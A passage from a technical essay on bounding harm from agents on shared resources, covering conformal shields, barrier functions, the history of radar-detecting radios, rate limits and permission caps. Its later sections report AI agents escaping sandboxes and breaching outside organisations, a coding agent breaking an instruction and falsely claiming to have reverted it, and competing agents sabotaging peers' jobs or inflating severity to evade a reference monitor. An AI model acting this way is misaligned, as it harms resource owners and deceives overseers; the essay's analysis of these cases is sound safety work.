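This limit of one in 2,000 holds however strongly the misses are correlated, and it is barely stricter than the one in 1,950 given earlier for independent misses. If the allowed actions are completely safe whenever the set contains the true state, the risk of harm is also at most 5%. The risk may be much lower, because a miss does no harm unless the agent picks an action that is unsafe in the true state. Any λ above zero uses up part of the same 5%.

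The position in step 3 of the calibration can't exceed M, so α can't be smaller than 1/(M + 1). A miss rate of 0.05% therefore requires at least 1,999 calibration readings. The 825 pictures in the taxiing study could support a rate of 0.12% at best, which adds up to about 12% over 100 steps. If α were set below 0.12%, the reported set would always contain all 15 states.

### Barrier functions for continuous quantities

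Quantities such as load, speed or radio power vary continuously. A *barrier function* h measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The agent may choose any action that satisfies

**rate of change of h ≥ −c · h**

where c is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it, so it never crosses.

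Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second, other users' load is constant, and the agent controls how fast its own traffic grows. Let h be the spare capacity and c = 0.1 per second. At a total load of 900, the agent may add up to 10 requests per second every second. At 990 it may add only 1.

The load measurement may be wrong. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for this. If the error never exceeds ε, the condition becomes

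**estimated rate of change of h − ε · (K₁ + K₂ · |u|) ≥ −c · estimated h**

Here u is the agent's action, and K₁ and K₂ reflect how much an error in the state estimate can distort the condition. When the effect of an action depends on the state, the K₂ term makes the margin larger for larger actions. In the server example, K₁ = 0.1 and K₂ = 0. With an error of up to 50 requests per second and a measured load of 900, the agent may increase its traffic by only 5 requests per second each second. At a measured load of 960, it must reduce its traffic because the true load may already be above the limit.

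Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. A program trained on 800 camera images estimated its tilt. The Segway left the safe region with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside when the function included a margin for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in that second run was 0.201, which slightly violated the assumption behind the safety proof.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, set the margin by conformal prediction. They choose the threshold using the largest error in each calibration run, rather than the error of each reading. With probability at least 1 − α, the error then stays below the threshold at every sampling time of a new run. They extend this guarantee to the times between samples by assuming a limit on how fast the error can grow.

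This replaces the union bound, because α already covers the whole run. A 5% risk requires at least 19 calibration runs. At 100 readings per run, that is 1,900 readings, about as many as before. However, only the runs have to be exchangeable, and the readings within a run may depend on one another in any way. The researchers must know the true state throughout calibration, and for somebody else's server, only the resource owner is likely to know it.

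### If the model omits a variable

Suppose the server in the first example shares a disk with a payroll system, and a large job delays the payroll even when the server is free. The model has a single "free" state whether or not the payroll is running, so the shield allows the job. If an engineer added the possible delay to the model without adding a way to observe the payroll system, a large job would be unsafe in every state, and the shield would never allow one.

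The same choice arises with a hidden receiver. If the model omits the receiver, the radio interferes with it. If the model always treats a hidden receiver as possible, the radio does not transmit unless another source, such as a register of protected users, rules the receiver out.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because the calibration labels come from the same list of states. The payroll would still be late even if the network recognised a free server 99.95% of the time.

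Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. This assumption fails when a variable is missing, because the same measured load may be safe on one occasion and harmful on another. Jahanshahi and Chen allow for variables the agent can't measure, but those variables must still be in the model and the calibration data.

### If the resource has changed since calibration

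A shield that models only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, keeps its guarantee when those likelihoods change. For example, a server can become saturated ten times as often as before without changing the list of possible transitions. The guarantee fails only if a new transition becomes possible, such as when an upgrade lets the load jump two levels at once.

A conformal shield is more sensitive. Suppose the reported set leaves out the true state in 1% of readings from a free or busy server and in 20% of readings from a saturated one. If the server is saturated 2% of the time, the overall miss rate is 1.4%. If traffic grows until the server is saturated 30% of the time, the miss rate rises to 6.7%, even though the network recognises each state as well as before.

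Barrier functions with a fixed margin fail similarly when a change pushes the measurement error above the assumed bound. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines barrier functions with *adaptive* conformal prediction, which adjusts the error bound during use. Like Overman and Bayati's controller, this method can correct only for observed errors, and on a shared resource the agent may never learn the true state.

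### If the shield is so cautious that the agent does nothing

Adding transitions, enlarging the reported set and widening the margin all make a shield safer but also make it block more actions. In one of Carr and colleagues' grid worlds, a rover had to reach the far corner without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover kept turning back to recharge and never arrived. Without a shield, it often arrived within 13 steps by risking an empty tank. The difference disappeared in longer episodes because the shielded rover could try again until it succeeded.

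Scarbro and colleagues' agents get stuck partly because their shield judges actions against a fixed threshold λ, and in some states no action meets it. Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, so they always allowed something, even when every option was dangerous. The fixed threshold prevents this and makes the bound for a whole run possible.

The operator then has to decide what a stuck agent should do. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, halting or alerting a person. Halting is safe for a radio but not for an agent halfway through a database conversion. Dean and colleagues describe a common workaround for barrier functions: when no action satisfies the safety condition, the controller may violate it at a high penalty. The controller can then always act, but it loses its guarantee when safety is hardest to maintain.

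Another response is to train the agent with a shield and then remove it. Carr and colleagues tried this after 1,000 episodes. Agents averaged 1,867 violations during learning and 502 afterwards when they removed the shield suddenly, compared with 27 and 5 when they phased it out gradually. They suggest this approach for cases in which a violation is unfortunate but not critical for safety. On a shared resource, other users would bear the effects of the violations and may disagree about how critical those violations are.

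More information can make a shield less restrictive without weakening it. In the grid world with a faster robot in pursuit, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves because the robot might have been nearby, and the agent scanned to narrow down where the robot could be. A coding agent could similarly ask the resource owner for the queue length before starting a large job.

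## What happened when radios had to protect other users

Since 2006, Wi-Fi-type devices in the United States have shared parts of the 5 GHz band with radars, on condition that they detect any nearby radar and move to another channel. The use of this technique, called *dynamic frequency selection* (DFS), is probably the longest field trial of sensing before acting. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US government's use of radio spectrum, helped to design the scheme and investigated its failures. Sanders, Drocella and colleagues (2019) review the history in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz … Devices*. They worked on DFS from the start, so they are partly judging their own work.

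### The rules for sharing with radar

Internet providers are the typical users. An access point on a roof or tower exchanges data with radios at customers' premises, called clients. In the US, only the access point has to listen for radar. It follows four steps:

1. *Check before use.* The access point listens to a channel for 60 seconds without transmitting. If it detects a radar, it picks another channel and starts again.
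2. *Monitor during use.* It keeps listening in the gaps between its own transmissions.
3. *Leave.* After detecting a radar, it has 10 seconds to move itself and its clients to another channel. During that time they may transmit for only about 260 milliseconds in total.
4. *Stay away.* It may not return to the channel for 30 minutes, and must then repeat the 60-second check.

A device must react to any radar signal above −62 dBm, or −64 dBm if it transmits with 200 milliwatts or more. dBm means decibels relative to one milliwatt, so −64 dBm is about 0.4 billionths of a watt. NTIA derived these thresholds from how much interference a radar can tolerate. Its tests found that radars begin to lose targets when interference reaches a quarter of the receiver's own noise (6 dB below it).

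A radar transmits and receives through the same antenna, and its signal weakens as much on the way to the device as the device's signal does on the way back. In decibels, this gives

**interference at the radar = radar signal at the device + device power − radar power**

Suppose a one-megawatt radar (90 dBm) reaches a one-watt device (30 dBm) at −64 dBm. The device's interference at the radar is −64 + 30 − 90 = −124 dBm. Even an ideal receiver has noise of about −114 dBm in a 1 MHz channel. The limit is a quarter of that, or −120 dBm, so the device is just within it. The radar antenna's gain cancels out, so the calculation works whether or not the beam points at the device.

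Radar should be an easy case for sensing. Most radars have a strong signal and keep the transmitter and receiver in the same place, which largely avoids the hidden-receiver problem.

Writing the test was the hard part. In 2004, NTIA tried prototypes from three manufacturers, and federal engineers concluded that most of the detection programs recognised only the signals in the draft test. The engineers then randomised the signals, over the industry's objections. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates non-government radio use, adopted the final procedure in 2006. One of its test signals imitated airport radars that detect dangerous winds, and a device had to detect at least 60% of that signal's bursts to pass.

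A device that misses a radar 40% of the time still has many chances to detect it. If the beam sweeps past every 20 seconds and misses are independent, the device misses all three passes in a 60-second check 6.4% of the time, and ten passes in a row about 0.01% of the time. Sanders and colleagues reason similarly that a device with any chance of detecting a radar will do so eventually, but for some devices the chance was close to zero.

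### Interference at airports

In early 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported interference to its airport weather radars. The interference was worst in San Juan, Puerto Rico, followed by the New York City area. It blacked out wedges of the radar display, which controllers watch for sudden wind changes that can bring down an aircraft.

Part 1 of the *Case Study* series (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010) describes two weeks of measurements in San Juan. Interference came from a cruise ship in one direction and from 5 GHz sharing devices in nine others. At the devices' locations, the radar signal was at least 40 dB, or 10,000 times, above the detection threshold. It almost never dropped below the threshold, even when the beam pointed the other way, because the antenna leaks some power in all directions. Weak signals and hidden users therefore cannot explain the missed detections.

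Local internet providers lent the team some of their devices:

- *Model A2* twice completed its 60-second check on a rooftop without detecting the radar, and began transmitting on the radar's frequency. It noticed the radar after three minutes the first time and five the second. Turned sideways, it took 12 minutes. Facing away, it had still not reacted after 15. Yet an apparently identical unit detected the FCC's test signal immediately every time.
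- *Model B1* detected neither the radar nor the test signal. Its menu also let the user turn DFS off.
- *Model C1* detected the test signal every time. The team had no opportunity to try it against the radar.

### Devices that could not recognise the radar

The test signal and the real radar sent almost identical pulses but spaced them differently. The test used a fixed interval of about 1,430 microseconds, whereas the radar has 24 intervals between 518 and 3,066 microseconds. In the second part of *Case Study*, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011) reproduced several of these intervals in a laboratory and ran 30 trials of each. The table gives the share of bursts that each device detected:

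| Device | FCC test signal | 518 µs | 838 µs | 3,066 µs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A3 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| A4 | 100% | 0% | 66% | 43% |
| A4, modified firmware | 100% | 100% | 73% | 93% |
| F1 | 90% | 100% | 100%* | 76% |
| G1 | 100% | 100% | 100%* | 100% |

*At 898 µs.

Model A2's miss rate was near zero on the test signal and near 100% on the radar signals the test was supposed to represent. (A perfect score in thirty trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.) Models F1 and G1 passed the same test and also detected the radar. Sanders and colleagues say that some manufacturers' engineers had believed they needed to detect one particular radar's signal, not radar pulses in general. After further trials with a real radar in Oklahoma City, the engineers added test signals that more closely resembled that radar's.

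A device's settings mattered too. Certification tests assumed that a device transmits 45% of the time and listens for the other 55%. Model A2's manual suggested transmitting 75% of the time. Carroll and colleagues measured how this affected detection of the FCC's own test signal:

| Time spent transmitting | Time spent listening | Bursts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
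| 75% (manual) | 25% | 40% |
| 95% (highest setting) | 5% | 0% |

A customer who followed the manual's suggestion therefore had a device that would have failed certification. The manufacturer probably suggested it because a radio sends no data while it listens.

Some devices also interfered from a neighbouring frequency. In San Juan, one device operated 10 MHz below the radar and still produced interference four times as strong as the radar's noise. Its certification listed a detection range of 11 MHz on either side, so it should have detected the radar. The original rules allowed a device to move by only one channel, which was not always far enough. In Oklahoma City, a gap of 20 MHz between the centre frequencies removed the visible interference, but Carroll and colleagues tested only five devices and never with the antennas pointed directly at each other.

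### Devices that their users altered

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the interference to devices failing to recognise radars and to unauthorised modifications by the people who installed or ran the devices. They blame the recognition failures on insufficient data about radar signals when DFS was designed.

Manufacturers sold the same device in many countries and let the user select the country from a menu. Selecting "USA" turned DFS on. Operators told one another that a device "improved" if they selected a country such as Brazil instead, because the device then skipped the 60-second check and never left a channel. Others replaced the supplied antenna with a high-gain dish to reach distant customers, although the certificate covered only the original antenna. Investigators in San Juan also found an illegally imported device with no working DFS.

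It is unclear which cause was more common. Carroll and colleagues name a manufacturer for only one of the nine directions in San Juan, and interference looks much the same on a radar whether the device causing it failed to detect the radar or had been altered. The cause matters for the remedy because a better detection program doesn't help if the user can turn it off. The FCC had manufacturers lock the country setting on US devices, and in 2014 it required them to secure the software against modification. It also widened the range of frequencies in which a device must detect radar, and stopped certifying new devices for nearly three years during the investigations.

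### Interference at rocket ranges

In a later set of cases, staff at Cape Canaveral aimed the beams of their rocket-tracking radars straight at interfering devices to make them leave, but none did.

Sanders and colleagues trace this to pulse rates again. A tracking radar waits for each pulse to return before it sends the next. An echo takes 12.4 microseconds per nautical mile of range, so following a rocket for 500 nautical miles requires an interval of 6.2 milliseconds, or about 160 pulses per second. The certification tests went no lower than about 300. The same radars can send up to 1,280 pulses per second, and Sanders and colleagues suspect somebody saw the higher figures in a database and assumed devices would detect the radars. The extra test signals added for the weather radars did not cover this case, and the tests still had this gap in 2019.

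Missed detections explain only a small part of the interference at the Cape, though. Range staff estimated that about 90% of it occurred in a neighbouring band, where the FCC has never required DFS. Investigators documented a few hundred cases in all, in hotels, restaurants, homes and cruise ships. Interference can pull a radar off its target. If a rocket's satellite-positioning beacon failed at the same time, safety officers might have to destroy the rocket even though it was flying normally.

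Persuading an operator to leave a frequency often did not help for long, because other operators found the channel free and moved in. Some devices also lost their settings after a power cut and restarted on the factory default channel without their operators noticing. An order to one operator therefore does little to protect a shared resource if every other operator's check shows it as free.

### Seven doubtful assumptions

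Sanders and colleagues list seven assumptions behind DFS. None held without exception or doubt:

| Assumption | How it fared |
|---|---|
| A device can detect radar while carrying traffic | Depends on how much time it spends listening |
| Listening at the access point also protects the radar from clients | Can fail when a client has a clearer path to the radar |
| The detection threshold is low enough | Holds for most places and conditions |
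| The test signals are varied enough | Failed for weather radars, then for rocket-tracking radars |
| Firmware updates leave DFS working | Failed for several devices |
| Installers follow the rules | Failed often at first, occasionally since |
| Sharing will not attract devices without DFS | Doubtful |

Under the second assumption, the hidden receiver problem can recur. If a hill blocks the radar's signal from reaching the access point but not one of its clients, the access point reports the channel as free and the client interferes with the radar. Sanders and colleagues knew of no such case, but one would be hard to distinguish from the others. The designers accepted this risk because radar detectors would have made client devices too expensive.

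Nobody recognised the seventh assumption when DFS was proposed. After the band opened, people illegally tuned other 5 GHz equipment into it or imported transmitters that had no US approval. Sanders and colleagues are cautious about the cause because software-tunable radios were spreading at the same time.

Sanders and colleagues draw eleven lessons, largely from these failures. They warn that a new sharing technique may take a decade to develop, and that regulators should set money aside for the interference that will probably follow its launch. They want tests to be as demanding as possible because manufacturers tend to build devices that only just pass them. They also stress the value of meeting in person. Some engineers understood what they had to detect only when they saw the pulses at NTIA's laboratory, after which all three visiting companies got their prototypes working reasonably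 well within about a week.

### Enforcement

The designers of DFS had not expected to need much enforcement. Sanders and colleagues list 53 FCC actions from 2007 to September 2019, nearly all over interference with airport weather radars:

| Type of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Notice of unauthorised operation | 17 |
| Notice of apparent liability (a proposed fine) | 17 |
| Forfeiture order (a fine) | 9 |
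| Consent decree (a settlement) | 7 |
| Ruling on a request for reconsideration | 2 |
| General warning letter | 1 |

The 53 actions involved 36 companies, and 22 of the actions concerned companies in Puerto Rico. One San Juan provider, Ayustar, appears four times between 2010 and 2013. Some operators kept breaking the rules after the FCC had fined them, even though they must have known they were disrupting a safety system.

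These figures are a poor guide to how often devices fail. The FCC publishes only completed investigations that led to public action, and it first has to find the device, which is hard. In Oklahoma City, a single transmitter produced dark wedges in several directions, sometimes with none in the direction of the transmitter itself. The San Juan team finished its work at the radar by the second day and spent the rest of the two weeks tracking down devices. Many devices broadcast a network name, which made them easier to find, but the rules did not require them to do so.

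The radar's operator does not see all the harm either. On the older receivers, wedges became faintly visible on the display only when interference reached a quarter of the noise. Carroll and colleagues warn that weaker interference may corrupt the weather data without leaving a visible mark.

### From sensing to central records

An airport radar stays in one place and its operator knows its frequency, so a device that can look up the radar does not have to detect it. In 2010, the FCC encouraged internet providers to use an online database when they installed devices near these weather radars. In other bands, regulators have made such records the main safeguard.

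Unused television channels were the first large case. The FCC's 2010 rules let a device rely on a database instead of sensing other users' signals. The database holds the coverage areas of television stations and the places where registered users operate wireless microphones. A device sends its location, and the database returns the channels it may use and how much power it may transmit at. This protects a viewer behind a hill as well as any other viewer, because the protected area does not depend on what the device can detect.

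The weak point was the device's location, which an installer could enter by hand. In 2015, American broadcasters complained to the FCC that many entries for fixed devices were false. The FCC later required these devices to determine their location automatically, much as it had stopped users of 5 GHz devices from choosing their country from a menu.

Spectrum sharing in the 3.5 GHz band uses both records and sensing, because the US Navy's radars move and the Navy does not publish their positions. Sensors along the coast detect the radars and notify a central allocator, the Spectrum Access System. The allocator keeps a register of transmitters' locations and antennas, and sets the channel and power each transmitter may use. After a sensor reports a radar, the allocator has 300 seconds to suspend the transmitters that could interfere or move them to another channel. It also adds up the predicted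 interference from all the transmitters, which a device that relies only on its own sensing cannot do.

Separating the sensor from the transmitter removes a conflict of interest, because the internet provider no longer gains by listening less. It also leaves far fewer sensors to inspect. But if one coastal sensor fails to detect a radar, every transmitter in the sensor's area can interfere with that radar, whereas independent sensors in each device would rarely all fail together.

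*The 6 GHz band* contains fixed microwave links, which rarely move and appear in the FCC's licence records. Under rules from 2020, a standard-power access point reports its location, the uncertainty of that location and its antenna height to an *automated frequency coordination* system. The system permits only channels and power levels that keep the predicted interference at each link below a quarter of the receiver's noise, the same proportion that NTIA found for radars. Unlike the allocator at 3.5 GHz, it does not have to add up the interference from many access points. Low-power indoor devices in this band do not consult the system and depend instead on a power limit, which the next section covers.

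Central records replace missed detections with other errors:

- *Unregistered users.* The system treats a receiver that is missing from the record as if it did not exist. If 3% of receivers are missing, no improvement in the calculation will protect them.
- *Wrong locations.* An access point that reports a position 10 km from its true one gets the permitted power for the wrong place.
- *Stale entries.* At 6 GHz, access points check in once a day, so a link that starts up after the morning's check may go unprotected until the next one.
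- *Crude propagation models.* If the model overestimates the loss between transmitter and receiver by 10 dB, the interference is ten times stronger than predicted. A planned quarter of the noise becomes two and a half times the noise.

These errors are easier to correct than a faulty detector in thousands of separate devices, because one new entry or a better model protects a receiver from every device that consults the system. The records also show who had permission to transmit where, which would have saved much of the searching in San Juan. However, an altered device can still ignore a database, just as it can ignore a radar.

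### Certifying a sensor once

Model C1 had detected every test signal in San Juan, but in Carroll and colleagues' laboratory it detected no test signals and none of the radar signals they tried. The FCC had certified the model, but the laboratory unit ran later firmware, and Carroll and colleagues believe one of the revisions had broken DFS. After the manufacturer supplied another update, the device detected the test signal and all 24 of the radar's intervals.

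The FCC generally does not require new tests after a firmware update, because testing is slow and expensive. When DFS was introduced, manufacturers had no test equipment for it, so an engineer could break the radar detector while changing something else and have no way to notice. Sanders and colleagues estimated in 2019 that NTIA's own equipment had cost about $650,000 in 2019 dollars. Manufacturers estimate informally that half of the devices are still in use ten years after purchase, which leaves time for many updates.

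A miss rate measured at certification applies to one set of signals, one choice of settings and one version of the software. Model A2 failed when the signals changed and again when the settings changed, and model C1 failed when the software changed. Similarly, if an operator tests a coding agent's command filter only once, the measured miss rate may no longer apply after the vendor updates the model or somebody gives the agent a new tool.

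NTIA buys devices from ordinary shops so that it tests what customers get. It can afford only a handful of these tests a year, and none of the professional devices that cost over $3,000. If updates had disabled DFS in 5% of models, five random checks would have a 23% chance of finding at least one of them, and it would take 59 checks to raise that chance to 95%. Sanders and colleagues conclude that the only way to be certain about an update seems to be to release it and wait to see whether it causes interference to weather radar.

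In hindsight, it would have been better to introduce the first devices at a few sites near radars and correct the tests before general sale. That would probably have caught model A2, which failed its first check in San Juan within a minute. It would not have caught model C1, whose detector worked until an update broke it.

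## Caps that hold without observation, for one agent and for many

A radio whose radar detector has failed can still be harmless if its transmitter is too weak to disturb anyone. The FCC relies on this for low-power indoor access points at 6 GHz, which don't listen for the licensed links or look them up. Each may radiate only about 3 milliwatts per megahertz, roughly a sixtieth of the limit for standard-power devices, and the building's walls absorb part of that. To keep the devices indoors, the FCC forbids weatherproof casings and battery power.

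Capping a software agent's rate of actions, permissions or spending does the same job, also without observation. The cap needs reliable enforcement and a credible estimate of the most harm one permitted action can do.

### Token buckets

Many online services limit requests with a *token bucket*:

1. The bucket starts with b tokens and never holds more than that.
2. New tokens arrive at a rate r. Any that don't fit are lost.
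3. Each action uses up one token. If the bucket is empty, the action waits or fails.

At the start of any period of length T, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and at most rT more arrive before the period ends. The agent can't use more tokens than that, so

**actions in time T ≤ rT + b**

If no single action can do more damage than d_max, then

**harm in time T ≤ (rT + b) · d_max**

With a refill rate of 10 calls a minute and a burst size of 50, an agent can make at most 60 calls in a minute, 650 in an hour and 14,450 in a day. The daily limit holds over any 24-hour period. A counter that resets on the hour gives a weaker bound. If it allows 5,000 calls an hour, an agent can make 10,000 within two minutes, half just before the reset and half just after.

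The parties can also start from the harm limit. Suppose they agree on $500 a day, and each call can use at most 5 cents' worth of the owner's computing time. The agent may then make 10,000 calls a day. With b = 50, the refill rate can be at most 9,950/1,440, or about 6.9 calls a minute.

No probability appears in the bound, so it is a hard limit. Its assumptions are about enforcement:

- The bucket must be somewhere the agent can't reset it.
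- It must cover every route to the resource. An agent with a capped API and an uncapped command line has no cap.
- An operator who registers ten accounts gets ten buckets.
- A token must stand for a roughly fixed amount of work. One call may ask for a single row of a database or for a million, so the owner may prefer to charge tokens by the row.

Even a perfectly enforced rate limit doesn't help if one call can do enormous damage. Suppose the agent's credential lets it delete a database worth $1 million. The bound for a day is then 14,450 calls × $1 million, or $14.45 billion, which is valid but too large to be useful. Lowering the rate doesn't fix this, because the first call can delete the database.

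### Limiting what one action can do

The bound becomes useful again if each kind of action has its own cap. If the agent can take at most N_k actions of kind k, each doing at most d_k of damage, the total harm is at most the sum of N_k · d_k. For example:

| Kind of action | Most per day | Worst damage each | Most harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | 14,450 | $0.01 | $144.50 |
| Edit a record | 200 | $2 | $400 |
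| Delete a table | 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The total is $544.50, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the zero in the last row. An operator gets that zero by giving the agent a credential that can't delete tables. Telling the agent not to delete them would not bring the figure to zero.

Isolation limits damage to the agent's own environment, such as a copy of a repository or a container with a fixed share of the processor. It fails if the agent can get out. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) cites two cases from July 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during security evaluations, falsely believing that everything they could reach was in scope.

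A hard spending limit protects an operator who isn't watching. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small set of test data. The agent chose a business-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicates of other services. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400, for an environment that should have cost about $30. A hard limit of $50 a month would have kept the bill to at most $300 without anyone checking, while an email alert at $50 would have depended on somebody reading it.

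Unlike these caps, reversible operations usually depend on observation. GoEX, a runtime for language-model agents that Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets an agent act first and a person judge the result afterwards. They argue that people find it easier to judge an outcome than to predict it from proposed code. GoEX combines an undo function with *damage confinement*, a cap set in advance on what an action can affect. Undo works only if somebody notices the harm in time. If a service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a deletion discovered after six weeks is permanent. Undoing an action can also cause harm, as Waghmare and Sufi found when a restored file erased a colleague's later edits.

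Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, go further and prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm. They take as an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is already most of the conclusion. The axiom is false when a person must approve each deletion, but it seems about right for an agent that acts without approval.

### What coding agents have damaged

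Al Hasan and Biswas looked for failures in everyday use, with no attacker involved. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 widely used coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures.

The annotators rated severity from 1 to 5 and gave 326 of the failures, or 60%, a 4 or a 5. A 4 means severe harm that can be repaired with a lot of manual work, and a 5 means immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of thousands of lines of working code. Of the incidents, 411 degraded a system, 170 lost data and 101 breached security, and some did more than one of these. Over 65% arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, tasks for which an agent normally needs permission to change things.

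The most common failures are ones that permissions or isolation could limit:

| Type of failure | Reports | Cap that could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit instruction | 221 | Permissions that match the instruction |
| Destructive operation | 134 | No permission to delete |
| Getting around an access control | 100 | Isolation enforced outside the agent |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach |
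| Breaking the host or deployment environment | 24 | Isolation |
| Exhausting computing resources | 14 | A quota on processor time and memory |
| Buying too much capacity | 2 | A spending limit |

One report can count under several types. Al Hasan and Biswas did not test any of these caps, so the table shows only where a cap could apply.

The first row gives the clearest reason not to rely on instructions. In one case, a developer told an agent to add code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent falsely claimed to have reverted the change. If the agent had lacked write access to that file, the outcome would not have depended on how it interpreted the instruction.

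These percentages cover only reported incidents. People rarely file an issue about a trivial failure, and the annotators removed bugs that had no operational impact, so the 60% share of severe cases is probably well above their share among all failures. The study gives no failure rate per run because nobody knows how many runs produced the 547 failures. Bug fixing may lead the list partly because people use agents for it so often.

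Issue reports have a further bias for shared resources, because the person who files one is usually the agent's own user, not someone whose server the agent slowed down. The 14 reports of exhausted resources are therefore probably very weak evidence of how often agents overload other people's systems.

### Agents that do not stop

A token bucket slows a runaway agent but never stops it, because rT keeps growing. At 10 calls a minute, an agent stuck in a loop makes about 100,000 calls in a week. Stopping it requires a cap N on the whole run, which gives

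**actions in time T ≤ min(rT + b, N)**

Most frameworks for building agents offer such a cap, for example on the number of turns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how often it is missing. The paper defines an *infinite agentic loop* as a cycle that keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective stopping condition. Developers sometimes leave out the framework's cap, turn it off, or put it where it limits something other than the cycle.

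Hou and colleagues wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for such cycles and checks whether any bound covers them. Among 6,549 repositories it reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the repositories. The program finds loops that could run without limit, but doesn't show that any of them has. It also can't detect an agent that has a working exit but makes no progress towards it, so 0.7% may well be too low.

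In one confirmed case, a function keeps calling a model as long as the model's response contains another web search request. The main loop has no other exit, because the code's "break" statement exits only an inner loop.

Each round of that loop also adds the latest messages to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. If every round adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments vendors charge for), the hundredth call sends 100,000 tokens. The hundred calls together process about 5 million, fifty times as many as if each had sent only 1,000. Capping the number of calls therefore doesn't limit cost well, and the operator should limit tokens or spending directly.

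Caps on turns also multiply when agents start other agents. If an agent may take 25 turns and can start a new agent on each turn, two levels allow 625 turns and three levels 15,625. A single budget that all the agents draw from avoids this.

### Permitted but not assigned

Permissions are usually broader than the task requires. A service account that runs automated builds can often cancel any job in a project, even if the agent using it is responsible for only one pipeline. Kanchi studied whether agents stay within their assignment when nothing forces them to.

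Each run placed two agents of the same model in a simulated build system. Each agent was assigned one pipeline in writing and had to finish it by round 12. Both needed the same limited pool of machines, and either could cancel or restart the other's jobs. No one told the agents to interfere. A simulation with optimal play showed that an agent could finish by round 9 or 10 without touching the other's pipeline.

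Kanchi varied three things:

- *Reward.* An agent earned either its own score or a relative reward of 50 + (own score − peer's score)/2.
- *Listing.* The action on the peer's pipeline either did or did not appear in a list of candidate actions. The agent had the tool for it in both cases.
- *Payoff.* The prompt either did or did not state what the action would achieve.

Under the relative reward, an agent that is failing with a score of 0 against a peer with 100 earns 0. If it ruins the peer's work, both have 0 and it earns 50. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent acted on its peer's pipeline:

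| Peer's action | Reward | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Either | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | Own score | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed | Own score | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed | Relative | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed | Relative | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

All the agents had the same permissions throughout, yet the rate went from 0% to 100% for one model. An operator should avoid listing other people's resources as options and rewarding agents for beating one another, but removing an item from a list does not cap what an agent can do. A result of 0 in 52 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and GLM-5 returned no text on about a third of its calls in two of the unlisted conditions. The motive is also in doubt, because the agent that started behind never finished its own work in any of 1,247 runs and so may not have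 been giving up a route it could have used.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never acted on a peer's resource in 100 runs across both of Kanchi's environments. The hardest condition had only ten runs per model, and in it Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 had each acted on a peer's resource nine times. When the newer models explained why they declined, they mostly cited harm or fairness, and much less often the assignment. Kanchi suspects that Opus 5.5 may have recognised the situation as a test.

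The second environment was a queue of security incidents in which two agents competed for the same slot. Kanchi tested two defences in it, with 40 runs for each combination of model and defence. One, a *reference monitor*, refuses any call to a target not assigned to the agent. In the other, a smaller language model reads each call together with the assignments and allows or denies it.

| Model | No defence: acted on peer's incident | No defence: peer missed its deadline | Missed with reference monitor | Missed with model as judge |
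|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The reference monitor and the judging model both stopped every action on a peer's incident. The monitor's result was guaranteed, because it blocks exactly what Kanchi counts as a violation. The monitor also adds no noticeable delay, whereas the judging model needed 10 to 30 extra calls per run.

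The one remaining missed deadline shows a gap in both defences. The queue gives the slot to the most severe incident, so an agent can push its peer out by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which is within its assignment. Some agents did this under each defence, and in one case it caused the peer to miss its deadline. A cap on which resources an agent may change does not limit how those changes affect everyone else. Kanchi points to newer systems that check an action's effects or purpose as well as its target, but nobody has yet shown that they work between competing agents.

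The reference monitor also needs an up-to-date record of who is responsible for what. Kanchi argues that organisations can't reissue permissions for every task, because assignments may change by the hour. Updating the monitor's record seems to involve much the same work, although it could be easier to automate if the ticketing system already holds the assignments.

### When many agents share a resource

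When each agent has its own cap, the total load allowed grows with the number of agents. A thousand agents with the bucket from the first example can together make 14.45 million calls a day, and 50,000 calls at the same instant if all their buckets are full. A resource owner who wants a guarantee must either have enough capacity for 50,000 simultaneous calls or put a second bucket on the agents' combined calls.

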